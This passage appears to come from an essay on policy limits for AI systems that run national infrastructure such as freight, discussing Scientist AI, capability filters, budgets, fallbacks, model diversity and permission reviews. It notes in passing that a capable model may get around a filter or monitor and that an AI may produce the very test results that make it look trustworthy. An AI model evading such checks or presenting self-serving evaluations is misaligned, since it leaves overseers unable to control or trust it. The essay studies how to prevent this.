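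- **Scientist AI.** Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) an AI that explains data and estimates how likely a statement is to be true, without goals of its own. It could also check other AIs by blocking any action that it thought too likely to cause harm.

Scoped delegation relies on permission checks, which can't detect that a delayed train will push a mayor to change a planning decision. Scientist AI could help, because a good forecaster might predict this. Parliament would still have to define which kinds of influence count as harm, and it would also depend on the forecaster's accuracy.

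### General models that do specialist work

The supporters who proposed bounded AI in early 2025 could point to models with very uneven abilities. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't reliably play noughts and crosses well. Nobody had designed such gaps for safety, though, and a developer may close one in the next model without considering what it was preventing.

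General models now also work on proteins, as AlphaFold does. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Narrow, specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. But a health ministry that wants new proteins can now rent a model that also writes speeches and software, so it has less reason to pay for a narrow one, which would probably be worse at reading research papers and fixing its own code.

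The ministry could put the general model inside a narrower system, for example behind a filter that lets through only messages about proteins. The system would then have fewer abilities than the model. But the filter is a limit on access, so it has the same weaknesses as a monitor, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way around it.

Limiting an AI's abilities protects mainly against the AI itself, and much less against its operator and developer. Even if a freight AI could only manage freight, its authority could still affect other domains in many of the same ways. It couldn't plan to influence an election if it had no concept of one, but the transport minister could still use it to hold up a newspaper's newsprint, and a stoppage would do just as much damage as under a more capable AI.

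### Limits that parliament can set

Parliament can reduce how much a mayor, or parliament itself, has to fear from whoever controls the trains, even though it can't control how the mayor responds to a late train. Each of the following limits weakens one route by which authority spreads, and each has a drawback.

Taking the AI's surplus every year stops it from building up resources, but also from saving for a new crane. Managers who would lose unspent money also tend to rush to spend it. Liebman and Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week earlier in the year, and that the information technology projects they bought in that last week were of lower quality. The treasury could instead hold the savings for cranes and release them project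 by project, though this would slow investment.

Independent data weakens the information route, but the ministry would have to pay people to count containers when the AI already supplies a figure for free. In most years the two figures would agree, so the counting would look like a waste of money.

A working fallback reduces dependence on AI, but people lose the skills needed to run it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "paradox of automation", in which people handle only rare emergencies and lack the everyday practice to handle them well. Junior staff may never learn the job, because AI has taken over the simple tasks they would have learned from. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that an AI could do more efficiently. If dispatchers ran the whole network one day in 30 and moved 10% less cargo that day, the country would lose about 0.3% of its freight capacity (0.1/30),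 and would also have to pay the dispatchers' wages.

Using different AI systems for different domains limits how much any one model or developer can withhold. It also protects against what Tomašev and colleagues call a "cognitive monoculture", where many services rely on a few models and can fail together. But inspectors have to test several systems instead of one, and the systems may coordinate badly. For example, a freight AI that had no access to the electricity system's plans might send electric trains into a power cut.

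A fixed review would prevent anyone from widening the mandate by accident. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments without any change to its own code. They recommend a new approval whenever its tools change. Zhang and Zhang note that an AI may have produced the test results that make it look trustworthy, so reviewers could also require evidence from an independent evaluator rather than rely on the AI's own record. However, reviews cause delays, and people who receive too many requests begin to approve them automatically. Parliament could reduce these problems by reviewing only changes that would raise the ceiling on the AI's permissions, and letting the AI adjust its permissions below that ceiling.

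The main objection to all these limits is that competition will erode them. Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to skip expensive safety checks to be faster or cheaper than their rivals. They propose "safety floors", checks that everyone must carry out for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. A floor works well among companies under the same law, because none can gain by skipping the check, but it does less about a foreign rival that isn't bound by such a law.

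How much competition erodes the limits depends on the domain. If the limits raised a country's port charges by 3%, some ships would unload elsewhere, but most of the country's own food and fuel would still have to come through its ports. AI research isn't tied to a place, and a company that waited three months for a review might fall behind one that didn't. Competition is therefore likely to erode limits fastest in AI research, which matters more strategically than almost any other domain.

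The limits also bring benefits that offset some of their cost. A better fallback, for example, reduces what the state would concede to anyone who threatened to stop the trains. But the state has to pay for the fallback every year, and a finance minister is most likely to cut it in years when nobody threatens anything.
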